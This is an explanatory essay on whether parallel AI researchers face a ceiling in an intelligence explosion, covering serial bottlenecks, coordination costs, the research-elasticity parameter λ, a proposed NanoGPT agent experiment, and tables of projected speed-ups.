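If 2 per cent of the work is sequential, ten workers finish 8.5 times as fast as one, a hundred finish 34 times as fast, and a thousand finish 48 times as fast. No number of workers can finish more than 50 times as fast. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) applies this law to AI and describes problems that appear to be sequential by nature, such as simulating some physical systems. To predict where a set of colliding balls will end up, a computer generally has to work through the collisions in order.

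*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts this with the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that people with more computers often take on a larger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. Similarly, a thousand times as many researchers could study many more questions, even if they answered none of them faster. This helps most when the questions don't depend on one another.

Economists have studied the choice between parallel and sequential research since the 1950s. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, modelled weapons development for the American air force and found that parallel projects were most worthwhile when the project aimed for a large technical advance. The best time to run them was early in a programme, while they were still cheap. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, adds that supporting more approaches is worthwhile when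 each is less likely to succeed and when success would be worth more.

If each approach independently has a 10 per cent chance of success, 22 approaches give a 90 per cent chance that at least one works. A thousand make success practically certain, but the extra 978 add less than 10 percentage points. The next stage still has to wait until one approach has worked. Starting it early can waste effort, as when a drug company prepares to manufacture a drug that then fails its trials.

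In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defines the generation time as the time one whole round of the feedback loop takes, from one AI system to its successor. Suppose the first generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times add up to 24 months, so the model predicts infinitely many generations within two years. If no generation can take less than one month, only five are complete by then. With such a minimum, progress may still be extremely fast, but it cannot become infinite at a finite date, however much each generation improves on the last.

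Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when developers could no longer shorten the generation time. According to Chan and colleagues, training runs can currently take three months or more. Developers could avoid such long runs by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training run, or by finding methods that need less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

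### The cost of coordination

The other reason for a ceiling is that researchers have to coordinate. They need to avoid overlapping plans, learn from each other's results and fit their work together. *The Novelty Bottleneck* refers to Brooks's law, named after the software engineer Fred Brooks, under which the burden of communication grows with the square of a team's size. This growth follows from the same count of pairs as before, but here each pair adds to the burden.

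Suppose everyone in a laboratory works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of that keeping up with each colleague. Ten people have a total of 355 hours a week left for research, and 40 people have 820. With 80 people, only 40 hours are left, because keeping up takes almost all their time. The laboratory cannot get more than 820 hours of research a week, however many people it hires. If better tools cut the time per colleague to 15 minutes, the maximum rises to 1,620 hours, with about 80 people.

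Real laboratories largely avoid this problem by dividing into teams. Wang and colleagues used a simple form of parallelization technology when they split a hundred agents into ten teams. This raised the limit on parallel research without making any agent more capable.

Trammell expects copies of an AI model to be much easier to coordinate than people, so he thinks switching from human to AI researchers could raise the ceiling on parallel research a great deal, but only once. If the number of copies then kept growing quickly, it could reach the new ceiling too.

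He considers the current lack of variety among copies a severe limitation, though he expects developers to overcome it eventually. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

The two reasons for a ceiling have different implications for whether ideas come from people or from contact between them, because coordination limits research only when researchers have to work with one another. Experiments that must be run one after another would slow down even researchers who never needed to speak to anyone.

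### A hundred times as many, or a hundred times as fast

An older argument about AI compares having a hundred times as many researchers with having researchers who think a hundred times as fast. Faster researchers can get through more rounds of work, each building on the best idea from the last, whereas adding researchers mainly makes the best idea in each round somewhat better.

Suppose each attempt to improve a method gains 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A hundred people working in parallel can make a hundred attempts in the time one person takes to make one, and keep the best, which gains about 3.5 points. In the same time, one person working a hundred times as fast can make a hundred attempts in a row, each building on the last, and gain about 100 points.

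However, this assumes that experiments speed up too. If half of an ordinary attempt is spent waiting for an experiment, and that wait stays the same, the fast researcher completes only about two attempts in the same period and gains 2 points, so the hundred ordinary researchers would do better.

In the idea production function, λ applies to the number of researchers, not their speed. Speeding up all research, including experiments, by a factor of 100 multiplies progress by 100 whatever λ is. Having 100 times as many researchers multiplies progress by 10 if λ is 0.5 and by 251 if λ is 1.2. Adding researchers therefore helps more than speeding up research by the same factor only if λ is above 1, as in the task where Wang and colleagues found that two agents working for six hours did better than one working for twelve.

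An operator with better chips can often run more copies of an AI, run faster copies, or combine the two, so the benefit is at least that of the better option. Davidson used a version of this argument to defend his 2023 model of AI takeoff. He argued that if research works badly in parallel, running fewer copies at higher speed becomes more valuable.

He also argued that evidence from human researchers makes parallel research look less effective than it is, partly because pay rises when a field expands. If spending on research doubles and salaries rise by a quarter, the number of researchers grows by only 60 per cent. An economist who measures research by spending may wrongly attribute the shortfall in results to duplicated work.

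The argument about pay gives reason to expect a higher λ, but a field with a λ of 1 could still have a ceiling. The argument about speed is a stronger answer to Trammell, since faster copies could finish their thinking sooner without adding more copies that have to coordinate. But an AI model normally produces each token after reading the ones before it, so a thousand times as many chips cannot make a single copy a thousand times as fast. Faster thinking also does little to speed up research when experiments already take up most of the time.

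### Testing for a ceiling

Trammell argues that nobody can properly forecast an explosion without knowing how fast the ceiling rises. He does not claim that the ceiling will prevent or delay one. He thinks AI could also speed up research without adding researchers. For example, each copy of an AI may become more intelligent, and copies will presumably not leave a laboratory to found competitors. The ceiling also has little effect on when AI will become able to do all research, because until then labour is probably the scarcer input.

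Other modellers accept the basic point. Ho and Whitfill caution in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the standard equation is likely to mislead far outside the range of past data, partly because only so much research can be done in parallel. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, point out that economists have tested these equations only against growth of a few per cent a year. Taken literally, the equations imply that infinite labour produces infinite progress in a finite time.

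*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a more gradual limit. A growing population of AI researchers might start with the tasks that are easiest to divide, and later additions would take on harder-to-divide ones. λ would then fall gradually as the population grew, without a ceiling at one particular size.

Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a well-defined problem and a fixed amount of time. One candidate problem is speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Researchers could see at what size additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

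A larger group gets further and so runs into harder problems, and the resulting slowdown could look like a loss from working in parallel. One way to avoid this mistake would be to compare how fast the groups are improving when they pass the same score. They then face the same remaining problems, so any difference in speed comes from their size or organisation.

The experiment would also need groups of several sizes, because a single comparison can't distinguish a low λ from a limit on how many agents can usefully work in parallel. Suppose a thousand times as many agents make progress 19 times as fast. A constant λ of 0.42 could produce that result, but so could a λ of 0.75 if extra agents stopped helping beyond 50 times the original number. With ten thousand times as many agents, the speed-up would be about 50-fold in the first case and still 19-fold in the second.

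Trammell's paper also suggests examining the improvements people have already made to NanoGPT's training. If each works equally well without the others, different researchers could in principle have found them all at the same time. If later improvements work only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in sequence. This analysis would be cheaper than running thousands of agents, but improvements that people happened to find in sequence may not be typical of what AI could find.

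### What a thousandfold increase does at first

The low end of Chan and colleagues' estimate is the equivalent of two million researchers, which would be a thousandfold increase for a company with two thousand. The table shows how much such an increase would immediately speed up progress, with technology held at its existing level, under different assumptions from the literature.

| Assumption | Rate of progress compared with before |
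|---|---|
| Every pair of researchers is productive (λ = 2) | about 1,000,000 times |
| Contacts per researcher grow as N^0.2, and ideas come from contacts | about 4,000 times |
| Researchers work independently (λ = 1) | 1,000 times |
| Contacts per researcher stay fixed, without duplication | 1,000 times |
| λ = 0.75 | 178 times |
| λ = 0.5 | 32 times |
| λ = 0.75, but only a 50-fold increase is usable | 19 times |
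| Henrich's formula, from 1,000 people to 1,000,000 | about 1.9 times |

The first row is unrealistic for people. In a group of a million, spending one minute a year on each colleague would take more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. The 4,000-fold figure extrapolates a pattern from phone records and co-authorships to a far larger proportional increase in group size than any in those data. It also assumes that additional contacts are as useful as existing ones.

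Henrich's figure is so low because only the best result counts in his model. The figure refers to the part of his formula that produces gains and leaves out the losses from imperfect copying.

If the number of contacts per researcher stays fixed, the contact view implies the same speed-up as independent work would give. The same was true for the laboratory that doubled its staff.

### Why the long-run levels nearly agree

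These initial speeds do not last, because ideas get harder to find. If research labour jumps a thousandfold and then grows at its old rate, technology eventually settles at 1,000^(λ/β) times the level it would otherwise have had. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which gives a level 8.7 times as high. Bloom and colleagues use λ = 1 and β = 3.1, which gives 9.3 times. These long-run levels differ by only about 7 per cent, although the initial speeds are 178 and 1,000 times the old one.

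The levels are so close because both pairs of values fit the same history, and only the ratio λ/β, about 0.3 here, can be estimated from that history. Anyone who assumes a larger benefit from additional researchers must also assume that ideas become harder to find at a faster rate.

After the jump, the speed-up shrinks faster with the higher β. When technology reaches twice the level it would otherwise have had, the thousandfold speed-up has fallen to 117-fold and the 178-fold speed-up to 34-fold. When technology reaches five times the level it would otherwise have had, they have fallen to about 7-fold and 4-fold.

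The next table shows technology over time, assuming research labour grows by 4 per cent a year before and after the jump. All levels are relative to a world without the jump.

| Assumption | After 1 month | After 1 year | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, β = 3.1 | 1.6 times | 3.3 times | 6.5 times | 9.3 times |
| λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 | 1.2 times | 2.1 times | 5.0 times | 8.7 times |
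| λ = 0.5, β = 1.55 | 1.03 times | 1.4 times | 3.4 times | 9.3 times |
| λ = 0.75, β = 2.4, only a 50-fold increase usable | 1.02 times | 1.2 times | 2.1 times | 3.4 times |

A forecast for the distant future therefore depends much less on λ than a forecast for the first year. After 50 years, technology is between 7 and 9 times as high in the three rows without a ceiling. After one month, the gain is 60 per cent with a λ of 1 and 3 per cent with a λ of one half, so society would have much less time to adapt if λ were 1.

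Unlike a low λ, a ceiling cannot be offset by adjusting β. The historical record provides the ratio λ/β, but not the level of the ceiling if past research never reached it. In the last row, researchers can never use more than a twentieth of the available labour, so even the long-run gain is much smaller. If better tools gradually made all the labour usable, technology would still reach 8.7 times the level it would otherwise have had, but later.

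These calculations leave out how better AI software adds to research labour, a feedback that would widen an early lead. With that feedback included, two forecasts that use the same λ/β can stay far apart for years if the ratio is close to 1, and if it is above 1 there is no long-run level at which they meet again.
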